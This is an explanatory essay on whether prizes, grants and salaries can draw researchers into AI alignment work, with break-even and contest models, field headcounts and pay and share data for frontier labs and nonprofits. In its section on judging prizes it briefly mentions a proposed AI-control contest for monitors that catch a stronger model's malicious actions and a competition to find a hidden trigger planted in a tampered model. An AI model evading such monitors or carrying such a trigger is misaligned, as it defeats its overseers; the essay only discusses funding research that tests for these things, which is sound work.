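# Competition for alignment researchers: prizes, grants, pay and employers' restrictions

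## The question, the employers and the forms of funding

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Few people do it full time. Most people who could do it well could also take a mainstream AI job, which here means a job at an AI company that mainly involves building or selling more capable systems. AI companies pay such people far more than most charities, universities or governments can. Funders who want more alignment research have tried prizes, grants and fellowships. It is unclear whether this money draws in anyone who would otherwise have held a mainstream AI job, and how employers respond if it does.

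An early and extreme version of the idea appeared in April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public discussion of AI risk. In *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, Riggs (2022) passed on another user's suggestion to give the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, and to add $100 million if they propose a solution that alignment researchers cannot refute. The fixed payments alone would total $1 billion. The suggestion assumed that everyone would accept except about twenty people in industry with exceptional pay. The purpose was to persuade the rest of the profession that the problem is hard. Riggs expected the thousand to fail and thought their failure would convince the others.

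One of the 70 comments on the post (LessWrong, 2022) proposed a different design, modelled on the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes for famous unsolved problems. Funders would announce enormous sums for progress on parts of the problem, such as corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction and shutdown), and would pay well even for trivial advances. The commenter expected "vast numbers of people" to work on this instead of their day jobs. He thought companies would then probably start "banning their staff from thinking about the problem", which he welcomed as the best possible publicity. The comment was half joking, as it also offered a few thousand dollars for spotting typos in research papers.

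Whether or not it was a joke, the exchange rests on three claims: that money can move capable people into alignment research, that prizes redirect effort even among people who already have jobs, and that firms respond with bans. Nobody in the thread offered evidence for any of them, and some could be true while others are false. For example, a salary might move people where a prize does not, and a firm might lose staff to alignment research and do nothing in response.

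Only a rule aimed specifically at alignment work would support the prediction that companies will ban it. A general rule against outside work, which many employment contracts contain, would exist with or without an alignment prize. Another commenter expected company leaders to be angry, to try to discredit the scheme and perhaps to threaten to fire anyone who accepted. A third replied that management has ordinary reasons to object when its best staff leave for three months, since it has customers to serve and contracts that grant no such leave. Both describe an employer saying no, but not necessarily a rule against alignment work in particular. The prediction also assumes that large numbers of staff have already dropped their work for alignment. If no funder has offered prizes large enough to cause that, the absence of bans does not refute the prediction.

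Some commenters looked for ways around the conflict. One suggested negotiating with the companies instead of approaching their staff individually. Another suggested staggering the absences over two years, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time, so that later groups could build on what earlier ones had tried.

### Who employs alignment researchers

The best available count covers technical safety researchers, a slightly wider group than alignment researchers. Technical safety also includes work such as evaluating models for dangerous abilities and protecting them against misuse. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in the same author's 2022 count. Its entries break down by type of employer as follows.

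| Type of employer | Largest entries | Technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies that train leading models | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15), Meta (5) | 90 |
| University groups | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15) | about 130 |
| Government bodies | UK AI Security Institute (50) | about 50 |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers | METR (31), Apart Research (30), Goodfire (29) | about 330 |

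These figures are rough, because the author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Readers objected that the companies' numbers looked too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and the author conceded that the count misses staff who work on safety only part of the time. Another reader noticed that revisions to past years had always gone upwards, and inferred that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. The field would still be small if the total were doubled. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, thought that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

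Because the field is small, individual moves matter. If a fellowship programme brings in thirty people who stay, a field of 600 grows by 5%.

The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, offer the mainstream AI jobs from which funders hope to draw people, but they also employ alignment researchers. An engineer can leave a mainstream AI job without leaving the company, for example by transferring from OpenAI's product work to its alignment team. Someone who moves from alignment work at a nonprofit to a lab's alignment team changes employer but does the same kind of work. One can therefore infer little about the supply of alignment research from the number of people leaving companies unless one also knows what they did before and after.

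Governments also employ researchers and fund research elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does both. Through *The Alignment Project*, it leads an international coalition that offered grants of up to £1 million. Applications have closed, and AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. Canada joined through CIFAR, a research organisation that committed $1 million. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported four new Canadian projects with funding of up to $165,000 a year.

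### Push and pull funding

Economists distinguish push funding from pull funding. *MSA Innovation Challenge 2023* (2023), from the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, defines push funding as paying for inputs and pull funding as paying for outputs and outcomes. Grants, fellowships and salaries are push funding, because they pay the researcher for doing the work, whatever the result. An inducement prize, which a funder announces in advance for solving a stated problem, is pull funding. Riggs's proposal combined the two, with the million as push funding and the hundred million as pull funding.

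Push funding is usually, but not always, paid before the work. AISI normally pays its grants monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. These grants still count as push funding because a team that does the agreed work can collect its money even if it finds nothing useful, whereas a prize contestant in the same position gets nothing.

Most philanthropic money for AI safety is push funding, according to *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay that argues for more pull funding, such as prizes. The standard example is the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a better algorithm to predict how users would rate films. A statistical test on held-out data determined the winner, and after three years the prize went to three teams that had joined together. *AI safety prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a funder might prefer a prize because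 applicants know things about their own ability that they cannot easily prove, and a prize means the funder does not have to guess.

Whether prizes suit alignment research is a separate question. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) lists three considerations for choosing how to fund research, which are whether the funder can describe the work, specify what would count as a successful solution, and identify the people most able to do it. To use a prize, a funder must be able to specify a successful solution but doesn't need to know who is most able to produce it.

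A prize for solving alignment as a whole would be hard to judge. A commenter on Riggs's post gave an example. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his co-authors had proposed that an AI system should remain uncertain about what humans want and treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it should stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that he had refuted the idea, but as far as the commenter knew, Russell did not agree. If they cannot agree on whether a proposal has failed, contestants have little reason to trust a panel to recognise one that succeeds. Another commenter wanted to appoint judges whose majority decision would be final. This would end arguments about who had won, but it would not remove contestants' doubts about the judges.

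*AI safety prizes* is also pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment in detail, and more hopeful about narrower targets, such as devices that verify what a data centre is computing. Contestants have reason to be cautious even when a prize has rules. In one XPRIZE competition described in *Pulling on AI safety with money*, several teams met the objective criteria but then failed a subjective judging round, and the organisers awarded no grand prize. Anyone who gives up a salary to compete takes on that risk as well as the risk that their research fails, and a prize has to be large enough to cover both. The essay suggests that investors would take on these risks by paying contestants' wages in return for a share of the winnings, as they do with start-ups.

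Grants and prizes also affect employers differently. Accepting a full-time grant usually means resigning or asking for leave, so the company has a vacancy. An employee can compete for a prize in the evenings and keep the job. Rules on outside work and on who owns an employee's ideas therefore matter more for prizes, while notice periods and forfeited shares matter more for grants.

A funder can use more than one form of funding. The economist Christopher Snyder and his co-authors described pull funding as a supplement to push funding, not a replacement for it, in a 2020 paper quoted in Statecraft's interview with him, *How to Shape a Market*.

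### Additionality and what happens when someone takes the money

Additionality is the part of the funded work that would not have happened without the funding. If a funder pays for ten researcher-years of alignment work, and the same people would have done six of them anyway, the additionality is four researcher-years, regardless of the quality of the work. Additionality is hard to measure because nobody observes what people would have done without the money.

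One attempt to imagine the money's effect at the very top of the talent pool came from Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. He proposed a prestigious fellowship worth, say, $5 million for a year of alignment work, open by invitation to people such as the mathematician Terence Tao. Unlike a prize, it would pay regardless of results. His essay and the LessWrong thread between them supply several of the cases below. When someone accepts money for alignment research, one of five things has happened:

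- The person leaves a mainstream AI job. An engineer who trains larger models at a frontier lab resigns to take an alignment fellowship.
- The person enters from outside AI. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, began working on alignment after an offer from Jan Leike at OpenAI, as Colbourn recounts.
- The person moves from one safety employer to another. Researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus and from AISI's alignment team founded a new alignment nonprofit, Resolution, according to FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*.
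- The person relabels existing work. A university group that has long studied why image classifiers fail on unusual pictures describes the same project as alignment in its next grant application.
- The person collects money for what he or she would have done anyway. A retired-sounding programmer in the LessWrong thread offered his services to MIRI if it would pay him for "roughly what I was going to do anyway".

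Some cases fall between these categories. The programmer had planned to spend the summer on a group theory textbook, and said that for a modest sum he could study one of MIRI's papers instead. Paying him would have had a little additionality because it would have changed what he read, though by his own estimate it would have produced no research. Moving between safety employers can also add to research if the new employer has more computing power or better colleagues, but it doesn't add a person to the field.

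Only researchers who leave mainstream AI jobs are pulled away in the strict sense. Each departure can both add a researcher to alignment and remove one from work on more capable systems, but the second effect can occur without the first. One commenter on Riggs's post pointed out that a researcher given five or ten times a year's salary might retire or take a long break.

How much the loss hurts the company depends on how easily it can refill the post. Another commenter put the number of "replacement-level" AI researchers, people who could step into an ordinary research job, at well over 10,000. If that is roughly right, the departure of a typical engineer barely slows a large company, and most of the benefit comes from the work the engineer does next. Recruiting from outside AI may therefore matter as much as pulling people away from AI companies. A mathematician or physicist who enters alignment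 also adds one researcher to the field, comes from a larger pool, and can often be hired without outbidding an AI company. Losing one of the few people it could not replace would hurt a lab more, but labs pay the most to keep those people.

Outsiders also have employers, though those employers have less at stake in AI. Colbourn suggested buying the employers' goodwill, for example by giving $5 million to Tao's university as well as $10 million to Tao.

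Yudkowsky, whom Colbourn quotes, objected to the whole approach. In his view, people who became famous in fields with quick, clear feedback may do poorly where such feedback is missing. They would not know where the real difficulties lie, and funders could not tell their good work from their bad. Another case that Colbourn reports gives some support to a milder version of this worry. The Chinese technology company Huawei recruited four winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous award in mathematics, and all four kept working close to their earlier research. Aaronson did change his subject, but he had known about alignment for years before the offer and had said publicly that a good technical problem would draw him in, so his case does not show how much the pay influenced him.

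Riggs and Colbourn each conceded that such offers might backfire by speeding up the building of more capable systems. Riggs worried that they could intensify the race to create artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) because more people would want to be first.

Colbourn replied to the doubters that someone should run the experiment, and he offered to contribute a significant fraction of his own wealth. By March 2023, when he published, he had approached people and organisations able to start such a fellowship and had found none willing to do so.

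## Theory: when a prize or grant is worth leaving a job for

A machine-learning researcher who earns $1M a year would give up $250,000 in pay if she took three months of unpaid leave to compete for an alignment prize. She should enter if pV + B > C, where p is her chance of winning, V is the prize, B is what the work is worth to her apart from money, and C is the pay she gives up.

### The break-even prize

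Suppose she has a 10% chance of winning and takes no particular pleasure in the work, so B is zero. She breaks even at a prize of $250,000 / 0.1, or $2.5M. This assumes she is indifferent to risk and values a 10% chance of $2.5M as highly as a certain $250,000, whereas most people would prefer the certain $250,000.

Economists often represent this caution with logarithmic utility. Under this assumption each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, so going from $1M to $2M matters as much as going from $2M to $4M. Say the researcher has $1M in savings, and leave tax and living costs aside. If she stays at work, she ends the three months with $1.25M. If she competes, she ends with $1M when she loses and $1M plus the prize when she wins. She is indifferent between the two when, in millions of dollars,

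0.9 × ln(1) + 0.1 × ln(1 + V) = ln(1.25).

Since ln(1) is zero, 1 + V must equal 1.25 to the tenth power, or about 9.3. The break-even prize is then about $8.3M, more than three times the earlier figure. In general, if her chance of winning is p and she would have wealth W left after losing, the break-even prize is V = W × [(1 + C/W)^(1/p) − 1]. Because the exponent is 1/p, the required prize rises very steeply as the chance of winning falls.

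| Chance of winning | Indifferent to risk | Logarithmic utility, $10M of wealth | Logarithmic utility, $1M of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.5M | $0.51M | $0.56M |
| 10% | $2.5M | $2.8M | $8.3M |
| 5% | $5M | $6.4M | $86M |
| 1% | $25M | $108M | about $5 quadrillion |

At a 1% chance of winning, the researcher with $1M would need a prize many times larger than the world economy's yearly output, so no prize would persuade her. The researcher with $10M would need $108M, which is close to the largest prizes ever offered. Secure future earnings work much like savings here, so someone who expects another decade at $1M a year can bear more risk than her savings alone would allow. The prize she would need probably lies between the last two columns.

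If her employer refuses leave and she has to resign, she also loses any unvested shares, which she would have come to own by staying, and may struggle to get an equivalent job afterwards. Suppose the lost shares are worth $150,000 beyond the pay already counted, and she has a one-in-five chance of spending an extra six months out of work, for an average loss of $100,000. Her total cost doubles to $500,000. At a 10% chance of winning, the break-even prize doubles to $5M if she is indifferent to risk. With logarithmic utility and $1M of wealth, it rises from $8.3M to about $57M, even if the risk of unemployment is treated as a certain loss of $100,000.

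Liking the work has a similarly large effect in the other direction. If the cautious researcher on leave values three months of alignment research at $100,000, whether she wins or loses, she needs about $2.8M instead of $8.3M. The studies of other sciences examine how much pay scientists actually give up for work they prefer.

Most of this calculation is unnecessary for a grant, because she can apply while she still has her job and resign only once she has the offer. If she is rejected, she loses little more than the time she spent applying. A grant of $250,000 would replace her pay in full. The 2022 proposal offered four times that, a fixed payment of $1M for three months. Anyone earning less than $4M a year would have gained by accepting it, even without the extra $100M.

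A prize can cost a funder more than grants if the contestants are cautious. Imagine ten equally able researchers on $1M a year, one of whom is sure to win. Grants that replace their pay would cost $2.5M in total. If they are all indifferent to risk, a prize of $2.5M would also attract all ten. If they are all cautious and have $1M each, the prize has to be $8.3M. The extra $5.8M compensates them for a risk that a large foundation could bear more cheaply. In exchange, the funder pays only for success and doesn't have to pick the ten people itself.

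### How much effort a contest buys

The chance of winning, taken as given so far, depends on who else enters and how hard they work. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study how firms and lobbyists compete for government favours. Each entrant chooses how much to spend on effort, with time counted at its money value, and their chance of winning equals their share of the total spending.

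If one entrant spends x competing for a prize of V and the others together spend Y, the first's expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. Another dollar of effort raises expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)², so the entrant stops when this equals one dollar. If n identical entrants who are indifferent to risk all follow this rule, each spends (n − 1)V/n². Corchón derives a more general form of this result in *The theory of contests*.

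For a $100,000 prize, two entrants would each put in $25,000 of effort, ten would each put in $9,000, and a hundred would each put in $990. Total effort rises towards the value of the prize as more people enter, but each person contributes less. At 2,000 working hours a year, $990 is about two hours' pay for someone who earns $1M a year and about one week's pay for someone who earns $50,000. A prize of this size should therefore lead people to work on the problem in their spare time, not to change careers. For a hundred entrants to put in $250,000 of effort each, the prize would have to be about $25M.

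Corchón also models people who choose between entering a contest and doing something else productive. The number who enter equals the square root of V/ρ, where V is the prize and ρ is the net return on the alternative. A funder who quadruples the prize therefore only doubles the number of entrants. If each entrant had to give up $250,000 to take part, in addition to the effort of competing, a $25M prize would attract ten people and a $100M prize would attract twenty.

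Differences between entrants matter more for who leaves a mainstream AI job. In Corchón's model, people stay out if their effort costs too much compared with their rivals'. His condition implies that someone facing ten equally placed rivals stays out if a given amount of useful work costs her over 11% more than it costs them. A lab researcher earning ten times an academic's salary would therefore have to be more than nine times as productive per hour to enter against ten academics. An open prize thus tends to attract students, academics and people between jobs, who give up less pay to enter, rather than employees of AI companies.

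The model uses the same hourly value for all time, which does not fit employees who compete in the evenings. They usually cannot sell their free time to their employer, so they give up less by competing then than during working hours.

The model also assumes that people judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) lets each entrant overestimate the effect of his own effort by a factor λ. Overconfidence always brings in more entrants, and it makes them work harder if λ is smaller than n − 1, as it nearly always is in a large contest. In the example with a hundred entrants, if each believes that his effort counts double, each spends about $1,940 instead of $990. The funder then gets $194,000 of work for a $100,000 prize, and the average entrant loses money. But overconfident entrants can deter realistic people with better options, which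 is a drawback for a funder who wants experts.

Researchers disagree about how well the model describes real behaviour. According to Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, people in laboratory contests spend significantly more than the theory predicts. Dickson et al. say that early studies of lobbying found the opposite, with people spending much less than the favours at stake were worth, and that economists have suggested risk aversion as one explanation. The result is best treated as a guide to the order of magnitude.

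Money is also only part of what contestants want. In autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did a quick study of whether to set up a very large alignment prize. As a benchmark, it used the Clay Institute's $1M prizes for solving each of seven mathematical problems. Another group had guessed that researchers had spent a million hours on one of the problems, and Rethink Priorities multiplied that by seven. If seven million hours is right, the prizes come to a dollar per hour, which is too little to explain most of the effort. The problems were already famous, and solving one would make a mathematician's career even without the prize.

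Rethink Priorities guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract 175,000 hours of work. A $1 billion prize would therefore cost about $5,700 per hour. The author would have been surprised if cutting the prize to $100M had made a major difference to the number of submissions. If the hours stayed the same, the smaller prize would cost about $570 per hour, close to the roughly $500 per hour that a researcher on $1M a year earns. The author, a self-described junior generalist, spent about sixteen hours on the study and later thought its comparison with the Clay prizes was too favourable. Even so, the figures support the study's suggestion that the money might do more as very large salaries. A salaried researcher works roughly full-time, while someone entering a contest may choose to spend only ten hours on it.

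### Why the best researchers cost the most

A salary of $1M is far from the top of the market. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains the highest pay with economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in talent can produce huge differences in income. The effect requires that one person's work can reach a very large market, as a singer's recording can but a plumber's repairs can't, and that buyers cannot make up for lower quality by hiring more people.

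Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both requirements. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and the same few models serve them all, so a slightly better training method improves the product for all of them at once. AI research meets the second requirement because computing power is scarce. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time, and a star researcher learns something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher does so from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much if they all learn the same two things.

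Pay can differ more than ability does, even when several people can replace a star. *Substitution and Superstars* (Perri, 2014) describes a task at which the star succeeds 90% of the time and an ordinary specialist 80% of the time. A team fails only if every member fails, so matching the star takes ln(0.1)/ln(0.2), or about 1.43 specialists. An employer would therefore pay the star about 43% more than a specialist for a success rate that is 12.5% higher. If specialists succeeded half the time, the star would earn more than three times as much as each of them.

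This makes the best people the hardest to hire away. A lab can recover a star's pay from its customers, and if it thinks it is in a race, it may highly value even a small improvement in its chances. A charity that funds alignment has no such revenue, even if the research is worth as much to the world. Epoch AI's rough chart puts top researchers' pay above $30M a year, so three months of their time would cost at least $7.5M. The 2022 proposal's fixed payment would have covered less than a seventh of that. The lab can also raise its offer once it learns that someone else is bidding.

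The same theory gives funders some reason not to bid for stars. If much of the pay gap comes from the size of the market, the gap in ability may be much smaller than the gap in pay. Epoch AI adds that top researchers are also valuable for managing teams and for the trade secrets they carry, such as the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. An alignment funder would be paying for all of this but has little use for some of it. But a good alignment method could spread to every model, as a good training method does, so small differences in ability might matter a great deal in alignment too. Nobody can settle this by measurement yet because, as Epoch AI concedes, there is no good way to quantify a researcher's quality.

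### Conditions for a good prize

A prize can be the wrong choice even if it is large enough to attract the right people. In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily verify a solution, and the contest can attract publicity. If the winner is predictable, the funder should give that person a grant instead. Publicity matters because a prize that brings fame draws more effort than the money alone would.

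Delaney also lists several drawbacks of prizes. Contestants may exploit badly written rules by meeting the stated criteria without producing what the funder wanted. Even with good rules, a large prize can draw people away from more important problems. Rivals have reason to hide early results, useful software and failed approaches from one another, so several teams may solve the same intermediate problem separately. Some capable people are too poor or too cautious to finance months of work in the hope of winning, a problem the break-even calculation quantifies.

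Alignment meets some of these conditions. Winners are hard to predict, especially if they come from outside the field, where funders know few people. Publicity is available, though Rethink Priorities found that a cash prize's size is only weakly connected to its prestige, and proposed recruiting prominent mathematicians as sponsors. One reader of *AI safety prizes* thought advocates overrate the importance of the prize money. In the reader's view, a blog's book review contest had been very good at finding talented writers, while much larger essay prizes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had been less successful. The reader put more weight on approaching likely entrants directly, giving quick feedback and making it easy to take part.

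Delaney expects independent, academic and nonprofit researchers to respond more to cash than lab employees do, and suggests that some prizes could exclude work done inside frontier labs. This fits the contest model. It also means that Delaney, who advocates prizes, does not see them mainly as a way to draw researchers out of the labs.

Secrecy could do considerable harm in a field of a few hundred people who rely on each other's tools and negative results. But the condition that alignment research most clearly fails to meet is that results be easy to verify.

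### Who decides that alignment is solved

Checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding it, but there is no comparable way to check a claim that a future AI system will reliably do what people intend. A system could pass every available test and still behave differently in a situation nobody tested. Specialists can also disagree about whether an idea has failed, as they did over Stuart Russell's off-switch proposal.

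A researcher who doubts the judges needs a larger prize to break even. If she has a 10% chance of finding the best solution and the judges have only a 50% chance of recognising it, her chance of being paid is 5%. The cautious researcher with $1M then needs a prize of about $86M instead of $8.3M. Judges can also reward work that merely looks good. Delaney warns that contestants who can guess what a panel likes will optimise for that.

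Solutions to narrower problems are easier to judge. Delaney suggests a contest in AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a set reliability and within a set computing budget. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with, and anyone can check whether a proposed trigger works. Rethink Priorities mentions an earlier idea from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that has since closed, to reward whoever fully reverse-engineers a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

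Meeting such targets may not bring anyone much closer to alignment. Delaney notes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could change direction within a year and leave a prize rewarding an abandoned approach. Rethink Priorities cited an estimate that zero to five people in the world were comparing alignment agendas to find out which problems deserve the most effort. Rethink Priorities wanted any prize question to have near-consensus support among alignment researchers, do well in a survey of the intended contestants, and survive criticism from someone highly sceptical of such prizes.

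A reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money* objected that where an alignment problem has a reliable numerical score, an AI system may already be able to work on it by trial and error, so a funder would hardly need a prize to attract people. The author replied that prizes suit problems where people can state the goal explicitly but don't know which methods would reach it, and that AI systems are worst at those. That is plausible for problems with no partial score, but it leaves a fairly narrow range of suitable problems, because the goal has to be precise enough for a judge to assess and the method too hard for automated search to find.

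Expert panels are the usual proposal for problems outside that band. Delaney describes a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that would pay out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that alignment was solved. A high bar protects the funder from paying for a false solution, but it also lowers every contestant's chance of being paid. Delaney thinks one big prize at the end is not the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. *Pulling on AI safety with money* would accept trusted judges and a looser rubric for such problems, but adds that the trust would take time to build.

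Another reader of Delaney's post proposed having ten successive juries judge the same year's work, the first after one year and the last after ten. Each would award $10M to whoever had done most to make things go well, so covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more about which ideas had held up, but contestants would have to wait longer for the money, which makes a prize worth less to them. Delaney argues that a funder whose investments are growing fast gains by paying later. A reader answered that this is true only if the funder expects higher returns than the contestants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a contestant values £2M next year no more than £1M today.

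Prizes for partial results make contestants' income less uncertain. If ten equally matched entrants competed for five equal awards, each entrant would have a 50% chance of winning, and the cautious researcher would need an award of about $560,000. The five awards would cost the funder $2.8M, compared with $8.3M for a single prize. Delaney would pay for intermediate results, and even for promising failures, if the winners shared what they found. Sharing also reduces secrecy and duplication. Judges would make more decisions, but each would concern a smaller claim.

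Funders can also combine push and pull funding. If a grant covers half of the cautious researcher's lost pay, the prize she needs with a 10% chance of winning falls from $8.3M to about $2.1M. For ten such researchers, the grants and the prize would together cost about $3.4M, which is less than half the cost of the prize alone but more than the $2.5M that full grants would cost. However, the funder would have to choose the ten people in advance.

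## Pay data: what alignment work and other AI work pay

The researcher in the break-even examples earns $1M a year. Epoch AI estimates that a typical frontier-lab researcher earns about the same, based on self-reported pay for two grades of OpenAI researcher on Levels.fyi. It estimates that an AI postdoc earns around $50,000, about a twentieth as much. Computer science professors earn somewhere in between, according to a 2024 survey.

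According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 in May 2026 for a safety researcher to study the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, an advertisement for a job on the same team, offers the same salary range plus shares. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advertised pay of $286,000 to $503,000 in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

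Pay at the very top of the market is known only from press reports. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a report that Meta offered $250M over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) instead uses company accounts, dividing the £258M that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent on staff by its 110 employees.

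| Position | Pay | Date | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI postdoc | about $50,000 a year | May 2026 | estimate from US National Science Foundation data | Epoch AI |
| Computer science professor | between a postdoc and a lab researcher | 2024 | survey | Epoch AI |
| Safety fellow at Anthropic | $3,850 a week (about $200,000 over a full year) | May 2026 | press report | IBTimes UK |
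| Technical staff at METR | $286,000–503,000 a year | 2026 | posted base salary | METR |
| Safety researcher at OpenAI | $295,000–445,000 a year, plus shares | May 2026 | posted base salary | IBTimes UK, OpenAI |
| Typical frontier-lab researcher | about $1M a year | May 2026 | estimate from self-reports | Epoch AI |
| Average employee of OpenAI in Britain | £2.3M a year, including shares | 2025 | company accounts | Ingham |
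| Most sought-after researchers | over $30M a year | May 2026 | estimate from press reports | Epoch AI |
| One researcher courted by Meta | $62.5M a year for four years | February 2026 | press report of an offer | Sanders and Schneier |

The bottom and top of the table are the least useful for a funder, because few postdocs are giving up a lab salary and few funders could compete for the people at the top, whose pay is also the least certain. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts the pay of the most senior researchers above $10M a year in particular cases, a third of Epoch AI's figure. It also cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100M, which he said nobody had accepted so far.

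The table has no rows for government researchers or people on independent grants, and METR is the only nonprofit in it. METR probably pays more than most nonprofits, since it promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. On base salary alone, METR is competitive with OpenAI. The top of METR's range is $58,000 above the top of OpenAI's range for safety researchers, and the bottom is $9,000 below the bottom of OpenAI's.

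### Shares, vesting and share sales

Base salary is the smaller part of what a frontier lab pays. OpenAI's British staff received an average of about $1.06M in salary and about $2M in shares in 2025, according to Infobae. Most of them were probably not researchers. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* puts the number of researchers in London at around 30, and the office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs. The researchers who build the leading models get the largest packages, so their average was presumably higher.

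Even excluding shares, the average salary is more than twice the top of the range OpenAI advertises for safety researchers in San Francisco. Cash bonuses may explain the gap, since advertised ranges usually leave them out.

The accounts of Anthropic's British subsidiary imply a lower figure, but for an earlier year. City AM's *Anthropic* article divided the subsidiary's 2024 staff costs by its 43 employees and got almost £560,000 each. The subsidiary had grown from six employees that year, so many of the 43 may have worked there for only a few months.

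Shares that an employee cannot sell are worth less to her than the same amount in cash. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* points out that the sum in OpenAI's accounts is the cost the company recorded for share awards, not money it paid out. OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so in practice its staff can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors. In October 2025 current and former employees reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of shares in such a sale, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 for a listing but had not decided on a date. Altman said in September that the listing would not happen that year because safety work had to make more progress first.

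Anthropic set a price of $83 a share for its first public sale in November 2026. At that price, the shares behind all staff options and share units were worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). This average is crude because it includes unvested awards and doesn't subtract tax or the cost of exercising options.

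The distribution is also very uneven, and the company's filing does not show how much each person holds. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites two outside estimates. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 non-founder employees would each hold at least $100M. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1M in vested shares before tax. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters, which wrote the article, could not verify them.

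Employees have a reason to stay because this wealth vests over time. Anthropic granted its chief financial officer options in 2024 at an exercise price of $1.30. A quarter vested after a year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* article. A hypothetical researcher who joined in November 2024 with 48,000 options on the same terms would have vested half of them by the time of the listing. Each further month at the company would bring her another 1,000 options, worth $81,700 at the listing price, or about $980,000 a year before tax. If she left for a grant that replaced her salary in full, she would still lose that amount. Three months of leave without vesting would cost her about $245,000 in options, as much as the researcher in the break-even examples gave up in salary.

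An employee who resigns early may not know how much she is giving up. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged a sale in which employees and other shareholders received $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If an employee left that month and valued her unvested shares at the sale price, her estimate would have been less than a third of their value at the listing.

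Vested shares have the opposite effect, because a cautious researcher needs a smaller prize the wealthier she is. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its next results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must set the number of shares, price and date of their sales in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. The listing may therefore make it harder to attract recent recruits, whose awards mostly haven't vested, and easier to attract early employees, who already own most of theirs.

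### Safety and mainstream jobs at the same lab

The available data do not show whether safety researchers at a lab earn less than equally senior colleagues who build products. If they do, some of them have already shown that they will give up pay for the work. The comparison would require base salary and share awards for both kinds of job at the same company and level. OpenAI's advertisements give a base salary range for safety jobs, the Levels.fyi estimate covers OpenAI researchers of every kind, and the British accounts mix researchers with sales staff. IBTimes UK described the safety range as what a senior machine-learning engineer earns at a frontier lab. If so, base salaries for safety work are not much lower, but the article does not compare the job with a particular mainstream one.

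OpenAI's $445,000 leaves out shares, so comparing it with the typical $1M doesn't show that safety researchers earn half as much. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5M per employee across the company in 2025. A safety researcher on $370,000, the middle of the advertised range, would receive $1.87M in total if she got the average award. She may well get less, since a few very large awards can raise the average, but her shares could still easily be worth more than her salary.

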